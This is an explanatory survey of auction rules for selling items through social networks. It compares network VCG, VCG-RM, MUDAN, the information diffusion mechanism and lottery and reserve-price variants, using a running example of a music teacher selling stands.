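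Network scientists call people who can cut others off from a network *articulation points*. Guo and Hao write that articulation points are rare in large, well-connected social networks, as do Zhang and colleagues and *Incentivize Diffusion with Fair Rewards* (2019). A rough calculation supports this. If links form at random and people have ten acquaintances on average, the chance that a given acquaintance of yours knows nobody else is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. If you have ten acquaintances, the chance that you are the only link for at least one of them is about one in 2,200.

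Critical inviters may be more common in sparser networks. *Statistical analysis of articulation points in configuration model networks* (2018) finds that as the average number of links rises from a low level, the share of articulation points in a random network first rises and then falls. *Articulation Points in Complex Networks* (2016) found a considerable share in many real networks, up to about 24 percent in infrastructure networks. Infrastructure networks are a poor guide to friendship networks, and many articulation points cut off only one or two people, who are unlikely to include the highest bidder. Still, critical inviters may not be rare when, for example, the buyers of specialised equipment know each other through a few dealers.

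In a dense network, where few buyers are the only link to others, the deficit disappears because the seller pays nobody to invite. In 2025 Guo and colleagues called a rule "degenerated" if a buyer's invitations never affect her utility. Li, Hao and Zhao (2022), in *Multi-Unit Diffusion Auctions with Intermediaries*, describe a rule that pays every inviter the same sum whatever she does. It passes the formal test of truthfulness only if people with nothing to gain from inviting always invite anyway. VCG is not degenerated, since Ben's invitation earns him 5 dollars, but in a dense network it gives most people as little reason to invite as a flat payment would.

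Even a small cost of inviting can then bring the deficit back. Suppose Ada and Dora both know Ben, and each message costs its sender ten cents. If Dora expects Ada to tell Ben, she gains nothing by telling him too, so she keeps quiet and saves ten cents. Ada is then a critical inviter again, and the teacher loses 4 dollars instead of gaining 3. If Ada also saves ten cents by not telling Emil, the loss grows to 6 dollars.

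*Learning to Diffuse* models repeated sales in which buyers choose whom to inform, and informing others uses up time, attention or goodwill. Honest bidding is still a best strategy in this model, but informing everyone is not.

### Inviters who do not bid

Li and colleagues (2024) report a rule for network sales that is efficient, truthful and individually rational, and never runs a deficit. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the people who pass on the news in their model are intermediaries, such as apps or brokers, who don't want the item. Each intermediary knows some other intermediaries and has its own customers, who bid but invite nobody. Every deal may involve costs, such as commission or shipping, which the seller knows and has to cover.

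Suppose Ada and Ben are brokers with no use for the stand. The teacher knows Ada and Dora, who bids 3. Ada knows Ben and has a customer, Emil, who bids 5. Ben's customers are Cleo, who bids 10, and a man who bids 8. There are no costs. The bids are in the same places as before, except that the 8 now comes from Ben's customer. VCG still charges Cleo 8 and pays Ada 7 and Ben 5, so the teacher still loses 4.

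But Ben's 5 dollars no longer serves a purpose. The proof that he must receive it assumed he could hide Cleo, claim that the stand was worth 9.99 to him, and buy it. A broker can't bid, so he gets nothing from the stand if he hides his customers. Li and colleagues explain that VCG pays intermediaries both to invite others and to bid honestly, even though they don't bid.

Their *critical neighbourhood auction* pays an intermediary less. For one item, her reward is the highest bid if she had left out certain contacts, minus the highest bid if she had taken no part. These contacts are all the other intermediaries she knows, plus the winner if the winner is her own customer. Without Ben, Ada would still bring in Emil's bid of 5, and the highest bid without her would be 3, so she receives 2. Without Cleo, Ben would still bring in a bid of 8, and the highest bid without him would be 5, so he receives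 3. The teacher collects 8, pays out 5 and keeps 3.

If Ben hid Cleo, his other customer would win. Without that customer, the highest bid would be Emil's 5, the same as if Ben had stayed away, so his reward would be 0. Hiding the other customer instead would also leave him with 0.

The 2022 paper by Li and colleagues works through a larger example, a sale of three identical items:

| | VCG | Critical neighbourhood auction |
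|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay | 34 | 34 |
| Intermediaries receive | 52 | 6 |
| Transaction costs | 4 | 4 |
| Seller's balance | −22 | 24 |

This seller would have earned 3 by selling only to her own customers. Li and colleagues prove that their auction never earns less than either that kind of sale or VCG.

In the 2024 version, the seller may scale the rewards down. For one item, she could pay each intermediary one percent of the VCG reward, and telling everyone would still be a best strategy, because an intermediary's income would still rise with the highest bid. The teacher would pay Ada 7 cents and Ben 5 cents. This works only if sending a message costs them less than that and they can't get the stand themselves. If Ben could buy it through a friend for 5 dollars and then auction it to his own customers for 8, he would gain 3 dollars. The critical neighbourhood auction pays him the same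 amount, so he would have no reason to do this there, but he would have a strong reason if the teacher offered him 5 cents.

The model also needs the seller to know the intermediaries' costs. *Customer Sharing in Economic Networks with Costs*, an earlier paper by Li, Hao and colleagues on selling one item, defends this assumption on the grounds that online platforms often charge a published commission and shipping costs are easy to check. It also concedes that the impossibility returns if the costs are private. If Ada is the only link between the teacher and a buyer, and only Ada knows what handling the sale costs her, she is in the same position as the owner in a trade between a buyer and a seller. VCG would again run a deficit equal to the whole gain from the sale.

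## Selling several units through a network

When a seller has one item, no efficient, truthful and individually rational rule earns her more than network VCG. With several identical units, another rule can earn more.

Suppose the music teacher has two stands to sell and each buyer wants only one. The network and the bids, in dollars, are the same as before. The teacher knows Ada (2) and Dora (3), Ada knows Ben (8) and Emil (5), and Ben knows Cleo (10). Total welfare is highest, at 18 dollars, when the stands go to Cleo and Ben.

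Network VCG works as it did for one stand, with each buyer's dependents removed along with her.

- Without Cleo, Ben and Emil would get the stands, worth 13. With her, the others get Ben's 8, so she pays 5.
- Without Ben and Cleo, Emil and Dora would get the stands, worth 8. With Ben, the others get Cleo's 10, so he receives 2.
- Without Ada and her three dependents, only Dora would be left, and the others' welfare would be 3. With Ada, it is 18, so she receives 15.

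Dora and Emil pay nothing. The teacher takes in 5 dollars and pays out 17, for a loss of 12. Ben gets a stand he values at 8 dollars and also receives 2 dollars.

### Cheaper payments for the same outcome

In a 2025 paper on truthful network sales, Guo and colleagues worked out the payments that earn the seller the most when $k$ units go to the $k$ highest bidders. They call the rule VCG-RM, for "revenue-maximising". A winner pays the $k$-th highest bid among the buyers who would remain without her and her dependents. A loser receives the $k$-th highest bid overall minus the $k$-th highest bid among the buyers who would remain without her and her dependents.

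With two stands for sale, Cleo pays the second-highest bid among the other four buyers, which is Emil's 5. Without Ben and Cleo, the second-highest bid is Dora's 3, so Ben pays 3. Without Ada and her dependents, Dora is the only bidder, so the second-highest bid is 0. The second-highest bid overall is 8, so Ada receives 8.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dora | Emil | Teacher's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
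| Bid | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 5 | |
| Payment under VCG | −15 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Payment under VCG-RM | −8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher now breaks even, and the stands still go to the people who value them most. Ada and Ben still can't gain by lying or by keeping the sale quiet:

| Buyer's choice | Gain under VCG | Gain under VCG-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Ada bids 2 and tells Ben and Emil | 15 | 8 |
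| Ada bids 2 and tells only Emil | 5 | 3 |
| Ada bids 2 and tells nobody | 2 | 2 |
| Ada bids 9 and tells Ben and Emil | 9 | 2 |
| Ben bids 8 and tells Cleo | 10 | 5 |
| Ben bids 8 and tells nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Ben bids 4 and tells Cleo | 7 | 2 |

Ben has less incentive to invite Cleo under the cheaper rule. He gains 5 dollars whether or not he tells her about the sale, because a winner's price depends only on people who would have heard of it without that winner. If sending the message cost him ten cents, he would keep quiet, and the second stand would go to Emil instead of Cleo. VCG would pay Ben 5 dollars more for telling her.

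### Why inviters need less than their full contribution

In the classical setting, Groves payments are the only ones that make an efficient rule truthful, so a seller there can't simply pay less. The proof relies on being able to move gradually from any report to any other, in both directions, but invitations can be misreported in only one direction. Ben can hide that he knows Cleo, but he can't pretend to know her if he doesn't, because the model rules out invented neighbours. The teacher therefore only has to make sure that Ben does at least as well when he knows Cleo as when he doesn't.

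This lets the seller set payments that depend on whom a buyer invites. In the Groves formula, $h_i$ still can't depend on buyer $i$'s bid, but it may now rise as buyer $i$ invites more people, so the seller takes back part of the welfare that the newcomers add.

Ada's reward can't be less than 8 dollars, for the same reason that Ben's couldn't be less than 5 in the sale of one stand. If she valued a stand at 7.99 dollars, she could get one free alongside Dora by telling nobody, so a truthful rule must pay her at least 7.99 dollars for telling everyone.

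She doesn't need 15, however. Her marginal contribution is so large because her invitations bring in buyers for both stands, and VCG pays her for the improvement on both. But if she invited no one, she could get only one stand for herself.

The difference between the two rules has a simple formula. Let $S_{k-1}$ be the sum of the $k-1$ highest bids in a group. For each buyer, VCG is more generous than VCG-RM by

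$$S_{k-1}(\text{all other buyers}) - S_{k-1}(\text{other buyers who are not dependents}).$$

For Ada this is 10 − 3 = 7, and for Ben it is 10 − 5 = 5. These add up to the 12 dollars. With one unit, $k-1$ is zero, so both sums are empty and payments are the same under both rules.

The teacher can still lose money under VCG-RM. With one stand she loses 4 dollars, as before. With two stands, if Ben bid 9, Ada's reward would rise to 9 while Ben and Cleo still paid 3 and 5, so the teacher would lose a dollar. But Cleo's bid no longer affects the teacher's balance. If Cleo bid 15, the teacher would still break even under VCG-RM, whereas under VCG the teacher's loss would grow from 12 dollars to 22.

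Takanashi, Kawasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency in Truthful Auctions via a Social Network*, had already noted that an efficient and truthful rule exists for buyers who want one unit each. It compares each buyer with the people closer to the seller, instead of with those who don't depend on her, so it also rewards people who invited nobody. For the two stands, it would pay Dora 8 dollars and Emil 5 or 6, and the teacher would lose 14.

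### Critical winning bids and two kinds of allocation

The payments for the two stands come from a general method, which builds on the earlier conditions for a truthful network sale: a buyer's prices for winning and for losing don't depend on her bid and never rise when she invites more people. Guo and colleagues call the lowest bid with which she would win her *critical winning bid*. Write $c_i(N_i')$ for this bid when buyer $i$ tells the neighbours in $N_i'$, and let $P_i$ and $L_i$ be her prices for winning and losing. Honest bidding requires $P_i - L_i = c_i$, and individual rationality requires $L_i(\varnothing) \le 0$. So if she tells all her neighbours,

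$$P_i(N_i) \;\le\; P_i(\varnothing) \;=\; L_i(\varnothing) + c_i(\varnothing) \;\le\; c_i(\varnothing),$$

$$L_i(N_i) \;=\; P_i(N_i) - c_i(N_i) \;\le\; c_i(\varnothing) - c_i(N_i).$$

The seller earns the most by setting both prices at these limits. This is truthful as long as $c_i$ never falls when a buyer invites more people, because a fall would raise the losing price. Guo and colleagues call an allocation rule with this property *invitation-depressed*. Giving identical units to the highest bidders is one such rule, because extra bidders only make it harder to win. For the two stands, Ben's critical winning bid is 3 if he tells nobody and 5 if he tells Cleo, so he would pay 3 if he won and receive 2 if he lost.

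An allocation rule is *invitation-promoted* if inviting more people never makes it harder for a buyer to win. Under such a rule, losers can't be charged, so the seller earns the most by paying them nothing and charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. The seller never runs a deficit, but the allocation can't always be efficient. Suppose the seller's only contact values an item at 1 and can invite someone who values it at 2. Efficiency requires the contact to lose the item if she invites that person, which an invitation-promoted rule doesn't allow.

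If an allocation rule has both properties, a buyer's invitations don't affect whether she wins, though they may change who else does. With the revenue-maximising payments, no buyer then gains by inviting others. In either case, the seller can calculate the payments by rerunning the allocation with different bids to find each buyer's critical winning bids.

### How two earlier rules failed

Before this method existed, researchers twice proposed no-deficit rules for several units and wrongly believed that they had proved them truthful.

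Zhao and colleagues proposed the generalised information diffusion mechanism (GIDM) in 2018. It gives each branch of the invitation network as many units as the branch has bidders among the top $k$. A buyer along the way may keep a unit instead of passing it down if her bid is high enough. Takanashi and colleagues corrected errors in the rule's description with help from one of its designers, but still found a network with four units where a buyer gains by not inviting others.

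Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-unit Auction over a Social Network*, explain the failure with seven buyers, a to g. The four highest bidders are all in b's branch, so that branch gets all four units, and f loses. If f hides g, one of those four bidders, the branch gets only three units and the fourth goes to a. Competition within the branch becomes tougher, so a buyer who would have kept a unit can no longer afford to, and f wins a unit for 6.

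Kawasaki, Barrot and colleagues (2019), in *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network*, tried to avoid this by keeping all the units in one market. Their rule, called DNA-MU, goes through the buyers in order of distance from the seller. A buyer can't shorten her distance by hiding neighbours. If $k'$ units are left, the next buyer's price is the $k'$-th highest bid among the other buyers who haven't won and aren't her dependents. She gets a unit if her bid is at least that price.

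Guo and colleagues give a counterexample with three units and six buyers:

```
Seller --- A (4)
   |
   +------ B (1) --- F (6)
             |
             +------ C (4) --- D (7) --- H (5)
```

| Buyer, in order | Price if D tells H | Result | Price if D hides H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bids 4) | 5 | loses | 4 | wins |
| B (bids 1) | 0 | wins | 0 | wins |
| F (bids 6) | 5 | wins | 7 | loses |
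| C (bids 4) | 4 | wins | 6 | loses |
| D (bids 7) | none left | loses | 6 | wins |

D gains a dollar by hiding H. Kawasaki and colleagues considered this kind of move in their proof and argued that hiding someone could only lower the prices of buyers earlier in the queue, which could only hurt the buyer doing the hiding. A's price does fall, from 5 to 4. But A then takes a unit, which raises the prices for F and C so much that both lose, leaving a unit for D.

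D can win with a bid of 6 if she hides H, but no bid wins if she tells H. DNA-MU pays losers nothing, so she isn't compensated for inviting H. Guo and colleagues left open whether changing only the payments could fix the rule. In this example it could not if D's value may be arbitrarily high. Her payment for losing would have to be a fixed sum, and a D with a high enough value would still prefer to hide H and buy a unit.

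Their own repair also changes the allocation. To win, a buyer must bid at least the $k$-th highest bid among the buyers who aren't her dependents, where $k$ is the original number of units and earlier winners are included. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, and the seller stops when the units run out. D then loses whether or not she tells H. The corrected rule is truthful and individually rational and never runs a deficit, but in this example it sells to B, F and C for a welfare of 11, when the best possible is 18.

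### Comparing the truthful rules

Two other truthful rules prevent this kind of manipulation by limiting who competes with whom. LDM-Tree sells in rounds, starting with the buyers nearest the seller, and leaves out most of those further away until the next round. Fang and colleagues point out that this requires some advance knowledge of the network. Their own rule, MUDAN, starts with the seller's contacts and picks out those who bid enough to win one of the remaining units. The buyer in this group who has told the most people gets a unit and pays the highest bid that fell short. Her neighbours then join, and the process repeats. MUDAN pays no rewards, because inviting people improves a buyer's chance of winning.

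Guo and colleagues compared the rules on an example with seven buyers and three units. The last two columns of this table show their results, and the others show what the same rules would do with the teacher's two stands.

| Rule | Who gets the stands | Welfare | Balance | Welfare, published example | Balance, published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Ben and Cleo | 18 | −12 | 109 | −203 |
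| VCG-RM | Ben and Cleo | 18 | 0 | 109 | 1 |
| Corrected DNA-MU | Ada and Ben | 10 | 3 | 103 | 4 |
| MUDAN | Ada and Ben | 10 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| LDM-Tree | Ada and Dora | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The published example favours the rules that Guo and colleagues propose, because LDM-Tree and MUDAN run out of units before they reach a buyer who values one at nearly 100. The seller can reach her only through others. Fang and colleagues simulated sales on three real social networks. A version of MUDAN for buyers who want several units came within 12 percent of the best possible welfare, while LDM-Tree fell 62 to 75 percent short. With the two stands, MUDAN also earns the teacher more than any other rule in the table.

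### Buyers who want a bundle

Guo and colleagues extend their method to sales of several different items, where each buyer wants one particular bundle and the seller knows which. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even without a network. A standard shortcut is to divide each bid by the square root of the number of items in its bundle, then accept bids from the highest score down, skipping any whose bundle overlaps with one already sold. With $k$ items, this always achieves at least $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the highest possible welfare.

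They apply this shortcut to everyone in the network, using the payments for invitation-depressed rules, and state that the result is truthful and individually rational but can run a deficit. However, the shortcut is not always invitation-depressed. Suppose the teacher is selling the two speakers again and knows Ada, who bids 12 for the pair, and Ben, who bids 5 for the left one. Ben knows Cleo, who bids 10 for the right one. The scores are 10 for Cleo, about 8.49 for Ada and 5 for Ben. If Ben tells Cleo about the sale, she gets the right speaker, which blocks Ada, and Ben gets the left one. If he doesn't tell her, Ada gets both.

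Inviting Cleo therefore helps Ben win, but the payment formula charges him what he would have had to bid without her. That is 8.49 dollars for a speaker worth 5 to him, so he does better by hiding her. The proof wrongly assumes that hiding neighbours can only remove competitors, when a neighbour may also be keeping a rival from winning. Network VCG avoids the problem by charging Ben 2 dollars, because Ada would get the pair, worth 12 to her, if he and Cleo were absent, and the others get only Cleo's 10 when he takes part.

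Guo and colleagues also propose a no-deficit rule, which goes through buyers in order of distance and sells to a buyer only if her score is the highest among everyone except her dependents. In the speaker sale, only Cleo qualifies, so she pays 8.49 and the left speaker goes unsold. Buyers also gain nothing by inviting others under this rule.

Selling is even harder when buyers may bid on any bundle. Li and Cao (2024), in *Combinatorial Diffusion Auction Design*, explain that a buyer can then sometimes make a bid that mimics inviting someone. Ben could choose not to invite Cleo and bid 15 for both items, counting her value as his own. With a single item, he reports only one value and can't combine hers with it.

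Their solution divides the sale into separate single-item auctions. The seller uses the reported network, but not the bids, to choose some buyers as distributors and exclude others from trading. The excluded buyers' bids set the prices. Each distributor receives a bundle and tries to resell it, as one lot, to her dependents through a truthful single-item network auction. If the resale would bring in too little, she may be able to keep a bundle set aside for her. Li and Cao prove that the whole procedure is truthful, individually rational and no-deficit. However, the seller cannot sell to the excluded buyers and must decide how to group the items before the resales begin.

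## Choosing a reward rule the seller can afford

No rule for selling one item through a network can be efficient, truthful, individually rational and no-deficit in every case, so a seller who wants to avoid a loss must give up at least one of the other three properties. The music teacher's sale of one stand shows the effects of each choice. She knows Ada (2) and Dora (3), Ada knows Ben (8) and Emil (5), and Ben knows Cleo (10), where the numbers are the buyers' values in dollars. Under network VCG, the stand goes to Cleo and the teacher loses 4 dollars.

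The seller could ignore the network and hold a second-price auction between Ada and Dora. Dora would win and pay 2 dollars, and total welfare would be 3. A reward rule is worth using only if it does better than this.

### Giving up efficiency

In 2017, Li and colleagues proposed the *information diffusion mechanism*, which sometimes lets a buyer in the referral chain leading to the highest bidder keep the item. The seller takes three steps.

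1. She lists the highest bidder's critical inviters in order, followed by the highest bidder. Here the list is Ada, Ben, Cleo.
2. She goes down the list. For each buyer, she removes the next person on the list and that person's dependents, and finds the highest bid that remains. The first buyer who made that bid herself gets the item. If there is no such buyer, the highest bidder gets it.
3. The winner pays the highest bid left without her and her dependents. Each buyer above the winner on the list receives the amount by which the highest remaining bid is greater without the next person's branch than without her own.

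Without Ben and Cleo, the highest bid is Emil's 5, so Ada doesn't get the stand. Without Cleo, the highest bid is Ben's 8, so he gets it. He pays 5, the highest bid without him and Cleo. Ada receives 5 − 3 = 2, because Dora's 3 is the highest bid without Ada's branch. The teacher keeps 3 dollars and total welfare is 8.

The rule works as if each buyer on the list could buy the item and resell it. Ada could have the stand for 3 dollars or pass it on for 5. It is worth only 2 to her, so she does better to pass it on and gain 2. Ben could have it for 5 and would gain 3 by keeping it. Passing it on would gain him nothing, because the best bid from anyone else outside Cleo's branch is also 5. Honest bidding is best because the seller makes the choice each buyer would have made, and the buyer's own bid affects neither price.

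The same holds for the other buyers. To win, Emil or Dora would have to outbid Cleo and pay 10. Cleo can't change the result, because the teacher leaves out her bid when deciding whether Ben should have the stand.

Inviting more people can only raise the price at which a buyer passes the item on. Ada earns her 2 dollars by telling both Ben and Emil. If she told only Ben, he would pay just 3, and if she told only Emil, he would win at 3. Either way, she would get nothing. But Ben gains 3 whether he tells Cleo or not.

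The seller never loses money, because the payments along the chain cancel and leave her the highest bid available without the first person on the list. In the example, Ben pays 5 and Ada receives 5 − 3 = 2, so the seller keeps 3. Network VCG would leave her this amount minus the later rewards, so it never earns more. A second-price auction among her own contacts can't earn more either, since removing the first person on the list leaves all her other contacts in place. Welfare is also at least as high as in that auction.

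The cost is the 2 dollars lost when the stand goes to Ben instead of Cleo. The loss can be much larger if the buyers form a line. Once the seller removes the second person's branch, nobody is left to compete with the first buyer, so the first buyer always gets the item for nothing.

The teacher could also keep Ada's 2 dollars. Xiao and colleagues define an *interruption agent* as a buyer who would become the only highest bidder if she took part but invited nobody. In their *interruption VCG mechanism*, the interruption agent closest to the seller gets the item and pays the highest bid among the buyers other than her and her dependents. Nobody else pays or receives anything. Ben is the closest interruption agent, so he gets the stand for 5 dollars. Welfare is still 8, but the teacher keeps all 5 dollars. Xiao and colleagues prove that the seller never earns less under this rule than under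 the information diffusion mechanism.

The rule is truthful, but inviting others never changes a buyer's utility. Suppose that each message costs its sender ten cents. Ada spends 20 cents to earn 2 dollars under the information diffusion mechanism, but she would earn nothing for the same 20 cents under the interruption rule, so she would not send the messages. Dora would then buy the stand for 2 dollars, as if the teacher had never tried to use the network.

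The interruption rule can also lead to a worse allocation. If the teacher didn't know Dora, Ada would be the closest interruption agent and would get the stand for free. The information diffusion mechanism would instead sell it to Ben for 5 dollars and give all of the money to Ada. The teacher would earn nothing in both cases, but welfare would be 8 under the information diffusion mechanism and only 2 under the interruption rule.

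Xiao and colleagues offer a variant in which a seller with a single contact chooses an amount $\delta$ in advance. If a later interruption agent's price exceeds the contact's bid by at least $\delta$, the seller sells to that agent, keeps $\delta$ of the price and gives the rest to the contact. With $\delta$ set at 1 dollar, Ben pays 5, Ada receives 4 and the teacher keeps 1. With $\delta$ at 7, no later buyer would pay enough and Ada would get the stand for nothing, so setting $\delta$ too high can leave the teacher with no revenue.

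### Giving up protection against overbidding

Efficiency and a balanced budget are compatible if the seller only has to deter buyers from bidding too low or hiding their neighbours. Xiao and colleagues call this weaker requirement *weak incentive compatibility*. Under full truthfulness, the teacher had to pay Ben 5 dollars because he could pretend to value the stand at 9.99. If she ignores that possibility, she has to pay him only what he could really gain by hiding Cleo, which is 8 − 5 = 3 dollars.

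This is his *participation reward*, the highest bid when he takes part but invites no one, minus the highest bid when he and his dependents are absent. The *participation VCG mechanism* is the same as network VCG except that it pays participation rewards:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid if the buyer invites no one | 3 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Highest bid without the buyer and any dependents | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
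| Participation reward | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Cleo gets the stand for 10 − 2 = 8 dollars, Ben receives 3 and the teacher keeps 5. Welfare is 10, the highest possible. The rewards can't exceed the winning bid because they cover separate parts of it. Ben's reward covers the rise from 5 to 8, and Cleo's covers the rise from 8 to 10. Among efficient and individually rational rules that meet the weaker requirement, none earns the seller more on any set of bids.

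But Ben gains by overbidding. If he bids 9, his reward rises to 4 and Cleo pays 9. The teacher still keeps 5, so the extra dollar comes from Cleo. Ben takes no risk, because if he bids 11 by mistake, he wins the stand for 5 dollars and gains 3, the same as with an honest bid. Cleo then doesn't get the stand, and welfare falls to 8.

Ada can gain even more by overbidding. If she bids 9, her participation reward is 9 − 3 = 6 dollars, Ben's falls to zero, and the teacher keeps only 3. If she bids too high and wins, she pays 3 dollars for a stand worth 2 to her, and loses a dollar. Xiao and colleagues defend the weaker requirement by arguing that false low bids may do more harm than false high ones, and that budgets may limit high bids. Neither argument is strong here, because Ada can try for 6 dollars at the risk of losing one. The rule is efficient only if buyers don't notice that they can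 easily gain by overbidding.

It also gives buyers no reason to invite others, because neither part of a participation reward depends on whom they tell. The *groupwise-pivotal referral mechanism* by Jeong and Lee corrects this. According to *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions*, this mechanism uses the same payments as the information diffusion mechanism but always gives the item to the highest bidder. Cleo gets the stand and pays 8. Ben receives 8 − 5 = 3, Ada receives 5 − 3 = 2, and the teacher keeps 3. Welfare is again 10.

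The teacher earns 2 dollars less than with participation rewards, but those 2 dollars give Ada a reason to spread the news. Participation rewards are better for the teacher if Ada would spread the news anyway, but if she wouldn't, they would leave the teacher with only Dora's 2 dollars. Overbidding can pay under this rule too, since Ben can raise his reward from 3 to 4 dollars by bidding 9.

### Giving up certainty

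A seller can keep buyers truthful and avoid a deficit if she assigns the item by lottery. Zhang and colleagues designed their *probabilistic diffusion mechanism* (2026) for buyers in a line, where other rules usually leave the item with the first buyer. All values must lie between 0 and a publicly known maximum, which the paper sets at 1.

Each buyer after the first wins with a probability equal to the amount by which her bid exceeds the highest earlier bid. The first buyer wins with the remaining probability. A later buyer who wins pays the average of her own bid and the highest earlier bid, and all of that money goes to the first buyer. Their example has four buyers:

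| Place in line | Value | Chance of winning | Payment to the first buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 20% | none |
| Second | 0.1 | 0% | none |
| Third | 0.4 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 60% | 0.7 |

Expected welfare is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72. The information diffusion mechanism would give the item to the first buyer, for a welfare of 0.2.

To see why honest bidding is best, let $m$ be the highest earlier bid and suppose that a later buyer with value $v$ bids $b$, where $b$ is above $m$. Her expected gain is

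$$(b-m)\left(v-\frac{m+b}{2}\right) = (b-m)\,v-\frac{b^2-m^2}{2}.$$

The expected gain has slope $v-b$, so it is highest when $b=v$. The same calculation works for the first buyer. If the highest bid in the line, $M$, is above her own value $v$, she expects to gain $v+(M-v)^2/2$, which rises with $M$. In the example she expects 0.52, compared with 0.2 if she told nobody. These are averages, so the argument applies to buyers who don't mind risk.

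Zhang and colleagues describe their welfare guarantee as a constant ratio, but what they prove is that expected welfare is at least $M^2/2$. Only buyers who outbid everyone before them matter. If their values are $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_n = M$, expected welfare is

$$(1-M+v_1)\,v_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n}(v_i-v_{i-1})\,v_i \;\ge\; v_1^2+\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{v_i^2-v_{i-1}^2}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{M^2}{2}.$$

The rule guarantees at least $M/2$ of the best possible welfare. That is half when the highest value equals the known maximum, but only 5 percent when the highest value is a tenth of the maximum. Zhang and colleagues point out that the highest value is unlikely to be small when there are many buyers.

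For other networks, the seller first puts the buyers into a random line in which each buyer comes after all of their critical inviters. One way is to sort the buyers by distance from the seller and shuffle those at the same distance. She then runs the lottery. The first buyer also pays the seller half the square of the highest bid left after removing that buyer and their dependents, so that the seller earns something.

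Suppose everyone knows the stand is worth at most 10 dollars to anybody. The teacher lines up Ada and Dora in random order, then Ben and Emil in random order, and puts Cleo last. Averaged over the four possible lines, expected welfare is 6.50 dollars. The charge, scaled to the 10-dollar maximum, is 45 cents if Ada comes first and 5 dollars if Dora does, so the teacher earns 2.73 dollars on average.

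Dora expects to gain 45 cents when she comes first, but she may pay 5 dollars for a stand worth 3 to her. Zhang and colleagues say that the seller can avoid such losses by spreading the charge differently over the possible results. Ben has nothing to gain by telling Cleo, because he can never come first. Zhang and colleagues mention a variant that would reward invitations by giving buyers with more neighbours a better chance of an early place.

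Expected welfare depends heavily on the known maximum. If the teacher cautiously set it at 100 dollars, the first buyer would win more than 90 percent of the time, and expected welfare would fall to 2.90 dollars, less than the 3 dollars from selling to Dora in the first place.

### Using what the seller knows in advance

Sellers often know roughly what buyers will pay, and can use this to set a reserve price. *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions* adds a reserve price to the information diffusion mechanism. A buyer on the list gets the item only if her bid also meets the reserve, and the reserve replaces any lower bid in the payment formulas. If anyone bids at least the reserve, the seller earns either the reserve or the highest bid that would remain without the first person on the list, whichever is higher.

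With a reserve of 4 dollars, Ben still pays 5, but Ada's reward falls from 2 dollars to 1 and the teacher earns 4. With a reserve of 5, the teacher earns 5 and Ada gets nothing, so she no longer has a financial reason to tell anyone. Part of what the teacher gains from the reserve therefore comes out of the rewards. A reserve of 9 excludes Ben, so the stand goes to Cleo for 9 dollars and welfare rises to 10, but with a reserve of 11 nobody would buy it.

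In a network, the reserve a buyer faces must not depend on her bid or her invitations. This rules out the reserve that would earn the most, which rises as people join because more buyers make a high bid more likely. An inviter may then have to pay the higher reserve. The paper's example has six buyers in three branches of two, with values equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best reserve is 0.5773, but if the winner hides the one person she can invite, it drops to 0.5664 and she pays less. According to the same paper, an earlier rule called maxViVa discourages invitations because it sets higher reserves for larger branches.

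The solution is to fix the reserve beforehand from a rough idea of the network. If $\bar v$ is the highest possible value and $\underline{k}$ is the number of buyers in the smallest branch that the seller expects, the reserve is

$$\gamma=\frac{\bar v}{(\underline{k}+1)^{1/\underline{k}}}.$$

This is 50 percent of the maximum if the smallest branch has one buyer, 58 percent if it has two and 67 percent if it has four. A seller who knows nothing about the network can safely assume it has one buyer.

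For values drawn independently and uniformly, the paper proves that this rule earns at least $1-1/\rho$ of the most that any seller could expect, where $\rho$ is the number of buyers she knows directly. The comparison is with a seller who can reach everybody herself and use the best possible reserve. The teacher knows two buyers, so the guarantee is only half. The rule actually does much better. If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars, the formulas in the paper give these expected revenues for her network:

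| Sale | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Ada and Dora only, with the best reserve | 4.17 |
| Information diffusion mechanism, no reserve | 4.67 |
| Information diffusion mechanism, reserve of 5 | 5.80 |
| All five buyers reached directly, with the best reserve | 6.72 |

The guarantee looks strongest when the seller already has many contacts and so needs the network least. With 20 contacts it is 95 percent, but under the same assumptions she would earn at least 90 percent by selling only to those 20. Finding more buyers could matter much more if values had no firm upper limit.

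A seller who knows how many people are in the network can do better still. *Optimal Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhao, 2023) describes a rule that the seller sets for a particular number of buyers, $k$. If exactly $k$ take part, she holds an ordinary auction with the best reserve price and pays no rewards. If fewer take part, she doesn't sell. If more take part, she sells only to a buyer who could have reduced the number to $k$ by inviting fewer people and would then have won.

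Suppose the teacher sets $k$ at 5 and values again range from 0 to 10. All five buyers take part, and Cleo wins and pays 8 dollars, all of which the teacher keeps. Welfare is 10. Ben doesn't hide Cleo, because with four buyers there would be no sale. If $k$ were 6, the teacher would sell nothing. At 4, Ben would get the stand for 5 dollars, and at 3 nobody would qualify. The teacher earns the most possible with the right $k$ but may earn nothing with a wrong one.

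Zhang, Zheng and Zhao use this to prove that no truthful and individually rational rule is best for every network. They suggest a safer alternative for a seller who doesn't know the number. She sells to the closest buyer who would win the auction if that buyer invited nobody. In the teacher's network, that buyer is Ben, who pays 5. The alternative has a revenue guarantee for every network but, like the interruption rule, doesn't pay buyers to invite others.

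### Spreading the rewards more widely

Most of these rules reward only critical inviters, who are probably rare in well-connected networks. *Incentivize Diffusion with Fair Rewards* proposes the *fair diffusion mechanism*, which also pays buyers who are on some route to the winner but are not essential. The teacher's original network has only one route to each person, so the fair diffusion mechanism gives the same result there as the information diffusion mechanism.

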